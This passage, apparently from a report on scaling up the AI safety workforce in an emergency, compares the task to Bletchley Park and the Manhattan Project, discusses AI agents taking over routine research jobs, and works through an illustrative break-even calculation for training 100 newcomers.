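The last difference in this group is that nearly everyone at Bletchley wanted Germany to lose, so managers did not have to persuade recruits that the work mattered. AI researchers disagree about how large the risks are and what to do about them, and some work for companies that compete to build more powerful systems. A sudden expansion would bring in people who had never thought about these questions. The career changers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* were motivated, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs, but they had chosen to come. People assigned to the work by an employer or government might care much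 less.

Martin and Halina accept one similarity with the Manhattan Project. Its scientists built a bomb that worked but failed to control how governments used it, even though a group in Chicago warned of an arms race. AI safety researchers could likewise find a serious danger and see their employer ignore it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that any government AI project have a board with legal power to block the training of new models, and protected ways for staff to object. Adding researchers would do little to fix a problem that their leaders had decided to tolerate.

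### What AI agents leave for beginners

Hut 6 became productive quickly because Gordon Welchman gave beginners narrow jobs such as sorting messages, making menus and typing out results. Equivalent jobs in AI safety include running standard experiments, labeling data and fixing small bugs. AI agents are also learning to do these jobs.

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Teams were moving towards AI agents that build entire features on their own. Today, an organization that divided its research into small, routine pieces would probably give many of those pieces to agents.

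Most of the technical organizations in the same interviews expected AI to take over more of the day-to-day experiments within two years, which would make people who can start new lines of research more valuable. People would probably still have to choose the questions, notice when an experiment measured the wrong thing and decide whether to believe the results.

Beginners are not very good at those jobs. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools, because they can see when the code is badly designed and correct it. Junior engineers often accept bad code and build programs that somebody has to rewrite. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good judgment about research.

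Capable newcomers can still interview the people who use a system, coordinate teams, explain results to officials, and check an agent's work against a clear standard. Someone from a hospital or power company can spot a dangerous mistake that an AI researcher would miss. Many of these jobs use skills people already have, so newcomers could become productive quickly.

The loss of routine jobs could still make it harder to train experts. Caracristi started by sorting messages and Helene Aldwinckle by registering them, and both learned a good deal about the material before taking on harder problems. If agents can do all the sorting, organizations may have to give newcomers some of it as training, even when an agent would be faster.

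AI tools may also shorten the learning itself. At any hour, a newcomer can ask a model to explain an unfamiliar method or find the fault in a program, which saves a mentor from answering simple questions. This probably helps most when the learner can test the answer by running the code. It helps less with judging which research is worth doing, and a learner who lets the model do everything may not learn much. The figures from MATS and Anthropic don't show whether fellows now become independent sooner. Programs could find out by comparing groups with similar mentors but different access to AI tools.

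### When a large intake pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why ramp-up time matters so much in a crisis. Suppose an organization takes on 100 newcomers, and each produces nothing for 6 months while using a quarter of a veteran's time. After that, each produces 70 percent of a veteran's output and needs no more help. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them for AI safety.

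During the 6 months of learning, the newcomers use 100 × 0.25 × 6 = 150 months of veterans' work. They then do as much work each month as 70 veterans, so they make up for this in another 150 ÷ 70 = 2.1 months, or about 8.1 months after they arrive. If learning takes only 3 months, they use only 75 months of veterans' work and make up for it about 4.1 months after they arrive.

In general, the time to break even is:

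ramp-up time × (1 + share of a veteran's time ÷ newcomer's later output)

Halving the ramp-up time therefore halves the time to break even. Changing the other assumptions has a smaller but still noticeable effect:

| Assumptions | Months to break even |
|---|---|
| Original case, with 6 months of learning | 8.1 |
| 3 months of learning | 4.1 |
| 12 months of learning | 16.3 |
| AI tools cut the help each newcomer needs to a tenth of a veteran's time | 6.9 |
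| AI tools double the veterans' output but not the newcomers' | 10.3 |
| Half of the newcomers leave when they finish learning | 10.3 |

AI tools could make a large intake more worthwhile if they save veterans time by taking over some of the teaching. They could make it less worthwhile if they help veterans much more than beginners, because each hour a veteran spends teaching then takes away more research.

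The length of the crisis matters even more. In the original case, the organization would lose a net 150 months of veterans' work if the emergency ended after 6 months, but gain 270 if it lasted a year. If learning took 3 months, it would gain 135 after 6 months and 555 after a year.

The calculation treats all work as equally valuable. This favors the newcomers, because a month of a veteran's time could be worth far more at the start of an emergency than later. The calculation also leaves out any harm newcomers do. A newcomer who wrongly approved a dangerous model could do enough harm to outweigh everything the whole intake produced.

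The number of teachers may also set a limit. Teaching the 100 newcomers would take 25 veterans working full time, more than the entire staff of a center with slightly over 20 people. An organization could partly avoid this limit by spreading the teaching across many mentors, as MATS does, or by taking a smaller group first and having its best members teach the next. Arthur Levenson was teaching new Americans in Hut 6 within about four months of his own arrival, but a short emergency would not leave time for a second round of teaching.
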